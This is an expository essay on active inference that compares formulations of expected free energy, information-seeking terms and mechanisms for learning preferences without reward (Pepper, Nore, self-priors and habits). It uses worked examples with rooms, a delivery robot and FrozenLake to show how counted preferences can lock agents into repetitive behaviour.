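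Champion and colleagues' larger aim was to derive all the published formulas for expected free energy from one definition. They considered two candidates. The first was risk over observations plus ambiguity. From it they could derive all four formulas they examined, two of them only as upper bounds, but they found no rigorous argument for why an agent should minimise it. The second was risk over states plus ambiguity, which has such an argument, based on the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states. But from this definition they could recover only the formula itself and a rearrangement of it, not the information form.

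Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed active inference, and his co-workers took another approach, using the physics of random systems to identify conditions under which all the formulas coincide. According to Champion and colleagues, the main condition is that random fluctuations are vanishingly small and the agent senses its surroundings almost perfectly. The ambiguity term is then redundant, but Friston's group keeps it in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. The information form therefore has no derivation for noisy, partly hidden worlds, where it would be most useful to an agent.

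### Mutual information under constraints

Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024), in *From pixels to planning*, also read expected free energy as mutual information that an agent maximises under constraints, and they call it a universal objective. The constraints are expected costs, where the cost of an outcome o is −ln P(o). Any lasting system has characteristic outcomes, such as a body temperature near 37 °C for a human, and the costs limit its search for information to those outcomes.

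Preferences are a strict constraint only when they give an outcome a probability of exactly zero. The penalty for that outcome is then infinite, and no amount of information can make up for it. Every other outcome has a finite penalty, which enough information can outweigh. At p = 0.6, the penalty for outcome 2 is 0.405 nats larger than for outcome 1, but an even chance of either outcome provides 0.693 nats of information, which more than makes up for the difference.

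The unknown in the mutual information can include more than the present state. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of information gain. Salience is the expected gain about hidden states, such as whether the lift is working today. Novelty is the expected gain about the parameters of the world model, such as how often the lift breaks down. The paper adds a third kind, the expected gain about which of several candidate models is right. It uses this third kind in a puzzle where an agent must discover the rule that determines which choices are correct, but sees a ball's colour only when it looks at that ball.

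*From pixels to planning* also applies the score to learning. The agent keeps Dirichlet counts, which are running tallies of how often it has inferred each combination of state and observation. It treats adding to a tally as an action it can take or refuse. Preferences aside, the agent favours updates that raise the mutual information between states and observations in its tallies.

Suppose the robot's tallies for the lift and the lamp are nine days for each correct reading and one for each wrong one, which gives a mutual information of 0.368 nats. Another day with a working lift and a lit lamp would raise it to 0.378, while a day with a working lift and an unlit lamp would lower it to 0.289. An agent that applied the rule strictly would record the first day and discard the second, so it would come to trust the lamp more than it should. Friston and colleagues include a sensitivity setting,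 and at a low value the agent records part of every update.

Kiefer treats expected free energy, empowerment and the maximum occupancy principle as ways of maximising entropy under different constraints. In expected free energy, the entropy is H(O), and the preferences and the ambiguity limit how the agent may raise it. Kiefer cites a claim that empowerment is the special case in which all plans are equally risky, but the two quantities have different variables. In the middle of a noise-free grid, an agent has 2 bits of empowerment, but it knows where each move leads, so I(S;O) is zero for every move. The link appears only in versions of active inference that also reward the agent for keeping its choice of plan open.

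### Information as a requirement

The standard score gives information a fixed weight of 1. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, replaces the fixed weight with a minimum amount of information. The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to

(prior probability of the plan) × exp(E[ln P(o)] + γ I)

where I is the mutual information between the observation and the unknown states and parameters together. The average of I over the plans must be at least the entropy of the preference distribution, and γ is the smallest weight that achieves this. Setting γ to 1 gives back the standard expected free energy.

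The two rooms show how γ behaves if the agent starts with no bias towards either room. At p = 0.6, the preference distribution has an entropy of 0.673 nats. Only room B provides information, so the agent must give B a probability of 97%, which takes a γ of about 5.4. At p = 0.9, the requirement falls to 0.325 nats, the probability of B to 47%, and γ to about 1.4. At p = 0.99, the agent meets the requirement with γ at zero. At p = 0.5, the agent would have to visit B with certainty, so γ grows until it reaches its cap. The agent takes its most probable action, so it now visits B whenever p is below about 0.89 instead of 0.8.

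Kouw compared this agent with a standard expected-free-energy planner and with Q-MDP, a planner that assumes all uncertainty will resolve without gathering information. In a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of two arms, the constrained agent and the standard planner both checked a cue first and found the reward on all 200 trials, while Q-MDP found it on 82%.

The two agents performed differently on a grid where the cue lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, away from both possible goals. The constrained agent always visited the cue and reached the right goal on 84% of trials. The standard planner never visited the cue and was right 45% of the time, which is about chance.

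This failure comes from the preferences, which assigned a probability of 0.998 to a reward and 0.001 each to a loss and an empty step. An empty step therefore has a log-preference of −6.91 nats, while a blind guess between the goals averages −3.45. The cue distinguishes two equally likely cases, so it provides at most 0.69 nats per step, which is too little to offset the penalty for empty steps, and going straight to a random goal scores better. When Kouw changed the preferences so that a blind guess was worse than waiting, the standard planner visited the cue every time and reached the right goal in 199 of 200 trials. It then did better than the constrained agent, which sometimes lingered in the corridor after reading the cue.

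Kouw presents the constraint as a way to demand exploration explicitly, with a weight that the agent solves for, so nobody has to tune it. The grid experiment supports this only in part. The agent had no preference about its position, its heading or the cue, and each of these added entropy to the preference distribution. No plan could meet the resulting requirement, so γ stayed at its cap of 1,000 and the agent prioritised information far above everything else. Kouw obtained intermediate values of γ by basing the requirement on the reward alone, but then somebody has to decide which observations count, and that decision affects behaviour as much as a weight would.

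A high weight on information can also reduce accuracy. In each trial of a third task, the agent had time either to probe a gate whose workings it didn't know or to read a cue about where the reward was, but not both. The constrained agent probed the gate for 29 trials, guessing the reward's location correctly in 34% of them, then switched to the cue and was correct on every later trial. The standard planner, with a weight of 1, stopped probing by trial 15. It was correct on 95.5% of all trials, compared with 90.5% for the constrained agent.

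### Where the information term comes from

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) trace information-seeking to the choice between two kinds of objective. An evidence objective maximises the expected log-preference, E[ln P(o)]. A divergence objective minimises D(Q(o)‖P(o)), the divergence of the forecast distribution of outcomes from the preferred one. In one simulation where the preference distribution had two peaks, the evidence objective put the whole forecast on the higher peak, while the divergence objective reproduced both.

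The negative of the divergence equals the expected log-preference plus the entropy of the observations, H(O). This entropy is the sum of the mutual information I(S;O) and the ambiguity H(O|S). An agent that minimises the divergence therefore also maximises information gain, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that directed exploration requires a divergence objective.

But the divergence objective rewards ambiguity as much as information. Add a room C to the example, where a coin toss decides between outcomes 1 and 2 and there is nothing to learn. At p = 0.6, the scores are:

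| | Evidence | Minus divergence | −G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A: certain | −0.511 | −0.511 | −0.511 |
| Room B: informative | −0.714 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| Room C: coin toss | −0.714 | −0.020 | −0.714 |

A divergence-minimising agent is indifferent between the coin toss and the informative room. Only expected free energy favours room B, because it also penalises ambiguity. Millidge and colleagues mention that the divergence objective also raises this second entropy, but their explanation needs more than that. Matching a distribution makes an agent seek variety, and the ambiguity penalty makes it seek variety that is informative.

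They also claim that evidence objectives effectively make an agent minimise information gain. The table doesn't support this, because the evidence score is the same for rooms B and C. An agent that follows it is indifferent to information and enters either room only if p is below 0.5. An evidence objective also allows exploration over several steps, as when the robot with ten deliveries tried the lift purely to earn more points. But it gives an agent no reason to seek information that it will never use.

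Millidge and colleagues think this extra reason may be worth having. When one option in an experiment is rewarded 90% of the time, people often choose it only about 90% of the time, even though they would win more by always choosing it. A divergence objective produces this behaviour, which reduces reward in a simple, unchanging task but might be worthwhile in a changing one. The researchers offer this as a prediction and did not test it on people.

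Kouw's mathematics suggests a different origin for the information term, namely the designer's choice rather than the agent's goals. Active inference minimises variational free energy to form beliefs about the present. Kouw writes down the corresponding quantity for a whole planning problem and fixes the agent's forecasts to those of its world model. Nearly all the terms then cancel, leaving the expected log-preference and a term that keeps the choice of plans close to its prior. This is an evidence objective with no reward for information, and Kouw gets that reward back only by imposing it as a separate requirement.

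### Utility as description length

The preference term has a second interpretation, in terms of data compression. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable outcomes and long ones to improbable outcomes. The ideal length for an outcome o is −ln P(o) nats. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, has argued that maximising expected utility is equivalent to steering the world so that a fixed code can describe it briefly. The code comes from a model that gives higher probability to outcomes with higher utility:

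E[−ln P(o)] = constant − βE[U(o)]

For the robot's parcels at β = 1, the description is 0.408 nats long for a parcel on time, 1.408 for a late one and 2.408 for a lost one. Each unit of lost utility adds one nat, so the plan with the shortest expected description also has the highest expected utility.

A commenter pointed out that the expected description length in Wentworth's argument is the preference term in expected free energy, and that Friston often builds P(o) from a utility function in the same way. The two objectives share only that term, so they can favor different choices. At p = 0.6, the expected description length is 0.511 nats for room A and 0.714 for room B, so an agent that only compresses chooses A. An active inference agent also subtracts the 0.693 nats it expects to learn in room B, so it chooses B.

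### Does active inference subsume expected utility?

*From pixels to planning* claims that minimising expected cost subsumes Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. This is true in the sense that, without the information term, −G is expected utility up to scale and a constant. But any sum contains each of its terms as a special case, so this doesn't show that the complete score is a better guide to action.

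In the 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues make the stronger claim that information-seeking does not reduce to optimising a value function of states, because the value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes. For example, visiting a room to see what is inside gives the agent no information if it already knows. They conclude that an agent can learn to infer but not to be curious, because the right response to an observation changes as the agent learns.

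The two rooms support part of this. At p = 0.6, outcome 1 for certain scores −0.511 and outcome 2 for certain scores −0.916. Room B gives an even chance of each and scores −0.020, which is higher than both. No utility function over the two outcomes can reproduce this ranking, because Room B's expected utility would be the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which can't exceed the larger one.

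Decision theory does not require utility to depend only on outcomes or states, though. Bowling and colleagues rank whole histories, and a history contains everything the agent has observed, which fixes its beliefs if it updates them by a known rule. Because mutual information is an average of information gains, the score for a single step is

−G = E[ln P(o) + D(Q(s|o)‖Q(s))]

The bracket assigns a number to each observation, given what came before it, and the agent maximises the average of that number. This is an expected utility, with a utility function that gives the agent utility for changing its beliefs. Expected utility over histories can therefore subsume the one-step score just as easily as the one-step score can subsume expected utility.

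## Learning preferences from experience without a reward

Expected free energy requires a preference distribution, but a designer doesn't have to supply one. An agent can start with equal preferences for everything and adjust them to fit its experience. Pepper, a preference-learning mechanism that Sajid and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this in the version of FrozenLake without rewards.

### How Pepper works

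Pepper first trains a world model, a neural network that compresses each image of the grid into a hidden state and predicts how that state changes after each action. During training, the agent seeks out places where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, which gives it varied data. After this training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the preferences can change.

The preferences are stored as Dirichlet counts, one per category, which all start at 1. The agent plays 50 episodes of 50 steps each. At every step it generates random sequences of actions, uses the frozen model to forecast their results up to 15 steps ahead, and acts on the sequence with the lowest expected free energy. After the episode, it updates the count of each category k:

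dₖ ← dₖ + α × (times the agent met category k)

The learning rate α determines how much each encounter changes the counts. The agent's preference for category k is that category's share of the counts, dₖ/d₀, where d₀ is the total. The new preferences guide the agent's actions in the next episode, which changes the counts again.

Suppose the delivery robot can wait between jobs in the hall or in the kitchen, and its counts for the two places start at (1,1). If it waits in the hall four times and α is 1, the counts become (5,1), and its preference for the hall rises from 0.5 to 0.833. Its log-preference is now 1.61 nats higher for the hall than for the kitchen.

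Pepper can learn preferences over outcomes or over states. In the outcome version, the categories are the four types of tile (neutral, hole, sub-goal and goal), which the agent can tell apart, though nothing marks one type as better than another. In the state version, the categories come from the world model, which describes each hidden state with 50 variables, each with 64 possible values, which gives 3,200 counts. According to the published algorithm, the agent counts the state that the model predicts from the past, before the model uses the current image. A poor world model could therefore fill the counts with states that the agent never visited.

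### The two planning scores

With preferences over outcomes r, the score of a plan is

−G = E[ln P(r)] + I(S;O) + I(Θ;O|S)

and with preferences over states it is

−G = −D(Q(s)‖P(s)) − H(O|S) + I(Θ;O|S)

Here Θ stands for the parameters of the world model. The first score is the information form of expected free energy, and the second is the form with risk over states, each with an added term for what the agent could learn about its model. Pepper computes the terms as follows:

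| Term | Method |
|---|---|
| E[ln P(r)], preferred outcomes | Take the logarithm of each category's share of the counts and average over the forecast |
| I(S;O), information about the state | Calculate the exact divergence between the beliefs about the state with and without the image |
| D(Q(s)‖P(s)), risk | Draw one state from the forecast and subtract its log-preference from its log-probability |
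| H(O\|S), ambiguity | Apply the standard entropy formula for Gaussian distributions to the predicted image |
| I(Θ;O\|S), information about the model | Measure the variance between the predictions of five models |

The last term normally shrinks as the models learn and their predictions converge. Pepper's models no longer learn, so their predictions for a given situation differ as much in the fiftieth episode as in the first. The term acts like a permanent preference for situations that are hard for the models to predict.

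Sajid and colleagues describe two ways of turning counts into preferences. Their main text uses Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a preference distribution at random and plans as if it were its true preferences. Distributions that fit the counts better are more likely to be drawn. For the outcome version, their appendix instead uses each outcome's share of the counts as the preference for that outcome.

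These methods differ most at the start. With counts of (1,1), the shares make the robot indifferent between the hall and the kitchen, but a random draw favours one of them by chance, with an average preference of 0.75 for the favoured room. The robot's first visits may then reinforce that preference. Once the counts reach (5,1), only one draw in 32 favours the kitchen.

### Information about one's own preferences

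Both of Pepper's mutual-information terms are about the world, with I(S;O) concerning the hidden state and I(Θ;O|S) the model's parameters. The agent learns its preferences only by counting, so it never chooses an action to find out what it prefers.

Other versions of active inference leave out the same term. The score in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* rewards information about how states produce observations and how actions change states, but not information about preferences. *Active inference*, an earlier paper by some of Pepper's developers, does suggest that an agent could explore to reduce uncertainty about its preferences, as it does for the rest of its model.

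The missing term is the mutual information between an outcome O and the preference parameters Φ, the unknown probabilities that the counts estimate:

I(O;Φ) = −Σ (dₖ/d₀) [ln(dₖ/d₀) − ψ(dₖ+1) + ψ(d₀+1)]

The formula comes from research on classifiers, where the unknown is the probability of each label. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) both derive it. The digamma function ψ is simple to use here because, for whole numbers, ψ(a+1) − ψ(b+1) is the sum 1/(b+1) + … + 1/a.

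In words, the formula takes the entropy of the agent's average preferences and subtracts the average entropy of all the preference distributions it considers possible. For two categories, it gives these values in nats:

| Counts | Entropy of average preferences | Average entropy | I(O;Φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| (5,1) | 0.451 | 0.381 | 0.070 |
| (3,3) | 0.693 | 0.617 | 0.076 |
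| (50,10) | 0.451 | 0.442 | 0.008 |

The first value matches the information from the robot's first trip in a lift of unknown reliability because the calculation is the same. The information falls as the preferences sharpen from (1,1) to (5,1), but most of the fall comes from the larger number of observations. With counts of (3,3), which have the same total but show no preference, the next outcome carries almost as little information as with (5,1).

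Adding this term to Pepper would encourage exploration only weakly. At (5,1), another wait in the hall would change the robot's beliefs about its preferences by 0.016 nats, and a wait in the kitchen would change them by 0.342 nats. The term therefore favours the kitchen by 0.326 nats, but the robot prefers the hall by 1.61 nats.

The same holds for any counts if each plan leads to a known outcome. The log-preference for outcome k plus the information gained from it equals

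ψ(dₖ+1) − ψ(d₀+1)

which is always higher for the outcome with the larger count. With the standard weight of 1, the new term shrinks the gap between the hall and the kitchen from 1.61 nats to 1.28 but can never reverse it. The robot would try the kitchen at (5,1) only if the information had a weight of about five.

### Is experience evidence of preference?

The count update and the formula for I(O;Φ) both assume that the outcomes an agent encounters are evidence of its preferences. The formula treats each outcome as a random draw from the agent's preference distribution. If outcomes arise for reasons unrelated to preferences, they carry no information about them, and the true mutual information is zero rather than 0.193 nats.

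One such reason is availability. If every route through the building crosses the hall, the robot will count the hall often, whatever it prefers. Sajid and colleagues saw this in FrozenLake, where neutral tiles cover much of the map and the learned outcome preferences favoured them. Suppose an agent moves at random and 90% of its steps land on neutral tiles. After 50 steps with α = 1, the count for neutral tiles would be about 46 out of 54, which gives a preference of 85% even though the agent never chose those tiles. A fairer estimate would compare the agent's visits with those of an agent that moves at random, and here it would show no preference.

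Chance can also affect which preferences an agent learns. *Active inference* reports an experiment with a simpler counting agent on a three-by-three lake with a hole and a Frisbee. The agent started with equal counts and did not update the rest of its model. In one set of runs, it came across the hole first, kept falling in, and learned to prefer holes. In another set, it kept reaching the Frisbee and learned to prefer that.

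The researchers also let an agent learn its preferences and its observation model together. Uncertainty about both made every location attractive at first. After five trials, the agent went straight to the hole, so the information terms had only delayed the habit.

The counts may depend very little on any earlier preference. Suppose the robot picks the hall or the kitchen with probabilities equal to their shares of the counts, and adds 1 to the count of whichever it picks. This process is a Pólya urn. If both counts start at 1, the hall's share eventually settles, but its final value differs from run to run, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A hundred identical robots in identical buildings would end up with a hundred different preferences, and each robot's counts would correspond to high confidence in its own preference.

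In this case, the first outcome carries 0.193 nats of information about where the robot's preferences will settle. It can't reveal an earlier preference because the robot didn't have one.

*Active inference* accepts this consequence. It counts an agent as successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and keeps to it, so an agent that reliably hides in holes has succeeded. Under this definition, the count update cannot get the preferences wrong, because the agent's history creates them. The word "evidence" is then misleading, and the agent has little reason to seek information about preferences that its search will shape.

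Human preferences also change without rewards. Schonberg and Katz review experiments that link such changes to which items people are exposed to, which they respond to, and where they look. This makes it plausible that familiarity can create a preference. But the count update can discover preferences only if people encounter things often because they already prefer them, which doesn't follow from this. Schonberg and Katz also propose that selective attention mechanisms in the brain promote these changes, whereas Pepper's counts weight every encounter equally.

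Experience is better evidence of preferences when it comes from someone who already has them and acts on them. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) proposes a method that learns the preference distribution from experts. An expert who repeatedly takes the stairs past a working lift probably has a reason, but an observer who never sees the alternatives can still mistake what was available for what the expert prefers.

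*Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) looks for a basis for preferences inside the agent. When the statistics of an agent's sensory input don't favour goal-seeking, tracking its own internal condition may sometimes be enough. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid a hole that damaged it, even if it had fallen in many times.

### Nore: attention in place of counting

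*Modelling non-reinforced preferences using selective attention* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2022) replaced Pepper's counting with a mechanism called Nore. Nore uses the same kind of frozen world model as Pepper and the same planning score with preferences over states, but it updates the agent's preferences differently after each episode.

Nore first assembles a set of memories. It keeps a random 30% of the states from the agent's real interactions and mixes them with imagined states. An exploratory planner generates the imagined states by searching for those with high expected information gain. States the agent has never visited can therefore influence its preferences.

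The memories then pass through two small neural networks. The first is an attention block, which strengthens some memories and weakens others. The second is a gating block, a recurrent network that decides what to store over time. Its output w updates the preferences:

P(s) ← βP(s) + αw

Here β controls how much of the old preferences the agent retains, and α is again a learning rate. A further step normalizes the result into probabilities. If β is below 1, old preferences fade unless new memories renew them, whereas Pepper's counts never decrease.

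Nore trains both networks to maximise the entropy of the preferences. In the two-place example, this objective would favour preferences of (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693 nats, over (0.833, 0.167), with 0.451 nats. Taken to its limit, it would leave the agent with no preferences, so any that remain must come from the memories and what the networks retain of them.

This entropy differs from the information in the previous formula. Counts of (3,3) and (1,1) both give preferences with the maximum entropy, but the next outcome provides much less information when the counts are (3,3). Nore keeps preferences broad without tracking how certain the agent is about them, so it doesn't supply the term that Pepper lacks.

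The researchers compared Nore with Pepper in FrozenLake, using 100-step episodes. On a map that never changed, a sample Pepper agent repeatedly built up the same preferences, while a sample Nore agent kept forming new ones until the last episode. The researchers also varied how often the map changed, from 0% (never) to 100% (at every step), and measured exploration by how much the agent's paths differed between episodes. Nore explored more at 50% and 75%. At 100%, only the Pepper agents learned to prefer two particular locations.

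These results show that how an agent learns its preferences can change how much it explores, even when its world model stays the same. They don't show which part of Nore is responsible, because Nore introduced imagined memories, fading and the entropy objective together. An experiment with Pepper suggests that fading matters. Sajid and colleagues tested a Pepper agent that still learned by plain counting but kept only its preferences from the last five episodes. It unlearned old preferences even on a fixed map and explored more consistently.

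One would expect a method that maximises the entropy of preferences to increase exploration, and more exploration isn't a benefit in itself. Nore's developers suggest that such agents might solve tasks with sparse rewards faster or learn broadly useful skills, but they did not test either idea.

### Preferences from random movement

In Pepper and Nore, the agent's preferences influence the experiences from which it learns them. Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, break this loop in a simulation of an infant with a sticker on its arm. Their agent first moves at random while learning a "self-prior", a preference distribution that matches how often it has had each observation.

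The simulated right hand has five positions, three of them above touch sensors on the left arm. With eight possible patterns of touch, there are 40 possible observations, and the agent prefers them all equally at the start. The agent already knows exactly how its body works, so it has no information to gain about the world, and any purposeful behaviour must come from the self-prior.

Before learning, the agent ignored a sticker on its arm. It then moved its hand at random for 10,000 steps without a sticker and learned that it feels a touch only where its hand is. When the researchers put a sticker elsewhere on the arm, the extra touch was unfamiliar. The agent moved its hand to the sticker, which made the two touches coincide and restored the familiar pattern. When the researchers moved the sticker, the agent moved its hand to the new position.

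The researchers next left the sticker in one position for 20,000 steps of random movement. Afterwards, the agent no longer reached consistently for a sticker in that position, but it still reached for one elsewhere. This shows that exposure alone can produce a preference, and it is a cleaner test than FrozenLake because the researchers controlled the exposure and kept the world model fixed. It also shows the weakness of the assumption, since an agent exposed to a fault for long enough would come to treat it as normal and lose its reason to correct it.

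Kim and colleagues object that Pepper's preferences over internal states do not explicitly combine learned preferences with fixed ones. Their formula multiplies the self-prior by a fixed distribution for essentials such as battery level, so that an agent could learn to prefer the hall without learning to prefer an empty battery. They left the fixed part out of their experiments, so how well the two work together is untested.

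They also built a version with continuous movement, in which the agent could remove the sticker by holding its hand there for ten steps. After 2,000 training episodes, it reached for the sticker, kept touching it and eventually removed it. The agent's preferences in this version came partly from how the researchers selected its data. About half of the training episodes included a sticker, but the researchers selected the data for the self-prior so that only about 5% did. If the agent had learned from all its episodes equally, stickers would have been familiar, and it would have had less reason to remove them.

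## How preferences over states and actions lead to over-exploitation

An agent that learns its preferences by counting what it encounters can get stuck returning to the same places. Each visit to a place strengthens the agent's preference for it, which makes another visit more likely. The same can happen with actions if the agent comes to prefer those it has already taken.

### Four visits to the same room

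In the two-room example, the agent gives up the certain outcome 1 in room A for the information in room B only if its preference for outcome 1 is below 0.8. Suppose that it learns this preference by counting outcomes, starting from (1,1), and that room B is locked at first. (If both rooms were open, the agent would start with B, because it has no preference yet and only B offers information.)

The table shows how much expected log-preference the agent would lose by choosing B over A once B opens. The agent enters B if this loss is below the 0.693 nats of information there. The figures are calculated, not experimental results, using each outcome's share of the counts as the agent's preference.

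| Visits to A | Counts | Preference for outcome 1 | Loss from entering B | Loss after adding information about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (3,1) | 0.750 | 0.549 | 0.417 |
| 3 | (4,1) | 0.800 | 0.693 | 0.542 |
| 4 | (5,1) | 0.833 | 0.805 | 0.642 |
| 5 | (6,1) | 0.857 | 0.896 | 0.725 |

After three visits, the agent is indifferent between the rooms. After four, the loss exceeds the information by 0.112 nats, and the agent declines room B. The agent prefers outcome 1 only because it has met it more often, since the outcome is no better than it was at the start. Further visits make the preference harder to overcome, because the loss keeps growing with the logarithm of the count while the information from room B never exceeds 0.693 nats.

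The last column includes the term that Pepper lacks, which is the information an outcome gives the agent about its own preferences. After four visits, this term gives room B an extra 0.163 nats, more than the gap of 0.112, so the agent still enters. After five visits, the gap is 0.203 and the term adds only 0.171, so the agent declines, and the lock-in comes just one visit later than it would without the term.

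An agent that draws its preferences at random from a distribution set by its counts, as the main version of Pepper does, settles on one room more gradually. It would still choose room B 33% of the time after four visits to room A, and 11% after nine.

Forgetting helps only if the agent's memory is short enough. An agent that remembers its last two visits never gets past counts of (3,1), so it enters room B whenever it can. An agent that remembers its last ten visits starts declining room B after four, just as it would with a perfect memory. It then keeps declining, because a new visit to room A replaces each one it forgets. Higher starting counts only postpone the problem. From (10,10), the agent declines room B after 31 visits.

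### Pepper on the lake

Sajid and colleagues ran ten Pepper agents on FrozenLake for 50 episodes at each of five levels of volatility. The map stayed fixed at 0%, changed every 40, 20 or 10 steps at 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, and changed at every step at 100%. These percentages are labels that only rank the levels.

They measured exploration by the Hausdorff distance between an agent's paths in different episodes, which is how far the most distant point on either path lies from the other path. If two paths are identical except that one includes a detour to a tile six steps from the other path, the distance is 6. A low value means that the agent takes similar paths in different episodes.

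On the fixed map, every agent with learned preferences over states kept to a small patch of the lake in every episode. In a sample agent, the counts kept building up on the same category of hidden state. Exploration was higher on changing maps and peaked at 50% volatility, where agents made long journeys from their starting tile.

At 100% volatility, exploration fell again. The agents learned to prefer two locations and went to whichever was nearer their starting point, no matter how the map changed. Sajid and colleagues interpret this as an ability to ignore noise. Exploration may also have fallen because Pepper counts predicted states, which at this volatility varied less than the states inferred with the current image. The counts could therefore concentrate in a few categories even though the map changed at every step.

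Part of the increase measured on changing maps may come from different starting tiles rather than from exploration. Every episode on the fixed map began on the same tile, but the starting tile varied on changing maps, which makes paths differ even if the agent barely moves. Starting tiles don't explain the differences among the four changing conditions, though. An agent that learned no preferences also changed its behaviour as the map became less stable, and Sajid and colleagues attribute its exploration entirely to uncertainty about hidden states. Uncertainty about preferences is therefore not the only reason volatility leads to exploration.

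It is also unclear whether the agents in the small patch were over-exploiting. Pepper's world model had stopped learning, so crossing the lake could not have improved it, and the agents had no task to fail. The experiment shows that counting can produce repetition, which would be a disadvantage for an agent that still had something to learn.

### Grey walls and short memories

A second experiment used TileWorld, a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and red and green floor tiles. Three agents played 50 episodes of 200 steps. In the volatile version, the floor switched every ten steps between its original layout and a random one.

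The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls, whether they learned preferences over states or over outcomes. Those that started next to a wall stayed where they were. Sajid and colleagues give three reasons: the preference for walls built up quickly, the room offered few distinct states, and the model could accurately predict what would happen next.

The changes affected only the floor, so an agent facing a wall could avoid seeing them. Varying the environment is therefore a limited remedy for over-exploitation, because an agent may find the part that stays the same and remain there. An agent may also learn nothing from variety, as with the display of random digits that Viteri and colleagues describe.

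Forgetting had a clearer effect. The five FrozenLake agents with a five-episode memory could unlearn old preferences even on a fixed map. Their exploration no longer rose and fell with volatility but increased slightly throughout. However, their hidden states filled only a small part of the space covered by the first ten agents' hidden states, which suggests that the agents with limited memory switched between familiar places more than they discovered new ones.

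Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that removing the reward also removes the only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They advise against using Pepper where someone needs to control the agent's behaviour, as in autonomous vehicles.

### Soft, hard and shaped goals

If a designer fixes the preferences, visits can't strengthen them, but how the designer specifies them still affects how much the agent learns. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Filippo Torresan, Ryota Kanai and Manuel Baltieri, December 2025) compares four kinds of fixed preference on a three-by-three grid. The agents started in the top left corner and had four moves to reach the bottom right. They could see where they were but had to learn what each action did. Six of the 256 possible plans reach the goal.

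A hard goal puts nearly all the preference on one tile. A soft goal spreads it over the grid according to each tile's distance from the goal. The designer can also shape either kind of goal by giving the agent a different preference distribution for each step, so that it prefers the first tile on a path, then the second, and so on. The researchers ran ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes:

| Preferences | Reaching the goal | Learning |
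|---|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth | Settled on one path |
| Soft, shaped | Slower, with some failures even after episode 17 | Settled on one path |
| Hard, unshaped | At the goal 14.2% of the time | Found all six paths |
| Soft, unshaped | At the goal 15% of the time | Found all six paths |

An agent can be at the goal only on the last of an episode's five steps, so a perfect score would be 20%. The last two figures, 14.2% and 15%, would therefore mean success in about 71% and 75% of episodes.

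The agents with shaped goals reached the goal more often but learned less about the effects of their actions, so whether they were over-exploiting depends on which of these we measure. An agent with a hard, shaped goal loses nothing by ignoring the other five paths if the task never changes, but it knows less about them, which matters if its usual path is blocked. Torresan and colleagues suggest that agents with unshaped goals might cope better with a blocked path, but they did not test this.

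Without shaping, fixed preferences can even encourage exploration. The unshaped agents' success dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered. Torresan and colleagues trace such failures to the risk term, which measures how far the forecast states diverge from the preferred ones.

Suppose that a hard goal gives the goal tile a preference of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. A familiar plan that reaches the goal first passes through three tiles that the agent doesn't prefer, with a risk of 4.61 each. The last step has a risk of 0.08, so the total is 13.90. Suppose also that the agent can't predict where an untried plan will lead, so its forecast gives every tile a probability of 1/9 at every step. The risk is then 1.91 per step, or 7.62 in total, so the untried plan scores better than the one that reaches the goal. With shaping, the familiar plan lands on the preferred tile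 at every step, and its total risk is 0.33.

This effect gives the agent a reason to try unfamiliar plans, even without a separate term for information. Some episodes fail as a result, but the agent learns where the plans lead, and their advantage then disappears. The agents also had two safeguards. A second score, which measures how well each plan fits the agent's observations, penalised plans with uncertain results. The agents then chose the action with the most support across all plans, instead of following the most probable one.

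Torresan and colleagues propose soft goals to limit the bias towards untried plans. Softening the goal doesn't help in the example: if the preference falls by a factor of e (about 2.72) with each extra tile of distance, the familiar plan has a total risk of 9.26 and the untried plan 2.47, a slightly larger difference than before. In the experiment, soft goals without shaping increased the time agents spent at the goal by less than one percentage point, and with shaping they made the agents less reliable.

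Weakening a preference therefore helps only if its strength is preventing exploration. This is the case in the two rooms, where lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 makes the agent enter room B. On the grid, the shaping mattered more than the preference's strength, because the shaping specified the whole path as well as the destination.

### Habits

An agent can also count its plans. In active inference, a habit is a learned preference over plans, which the agent stores as Dirichlet counts. Each time it carries out a plan, it adds 1 to that plan's count. The score of a plan then becomes

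ln(plan's share of the counts) − G

where G is the expected free energy from before. The first term is the log-prior, which has a weight of 1 here.

Suppose the delivery robot knows two equally good routes, but the second would also give it one bit (0.693 nats) of information. With counts of (1,1), it would choose the second route. If a closed door forces it to take the first route once, the counts become (2,1), and the log-prior favours the first route by ln 2, which exactly cancels the one-bit advantage of the second. After a second trip, the log-prior favours the first route by ln 3 (1.099 nats), which is more than one bit, so the robot keeps taking the first route even after the door reopens.

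Two repeats are enough here, while the agent in the two rooms needed four visits. Room B still gives the agent its preferred outcome half the time, so the agent loses only half the difference in log-preference by entering it, but loses the whole difference by choosing the unfamiliar plan.

Habits also differ from learned preferences over outcomes in how they form. *Everything is connected*, which models how delusions form, points out that a habit gets stronger each time the agent performs it, whether or not the agent prefers the result. Even if the robot's first route made every parcel late, with a penalty of 1 nat, two trips would make the habit strong enough to outweigh that penalty. Once a habit is established, outcomes and beliefs influence the agent's actions less and less, but its actions continue to influence its beliefs.

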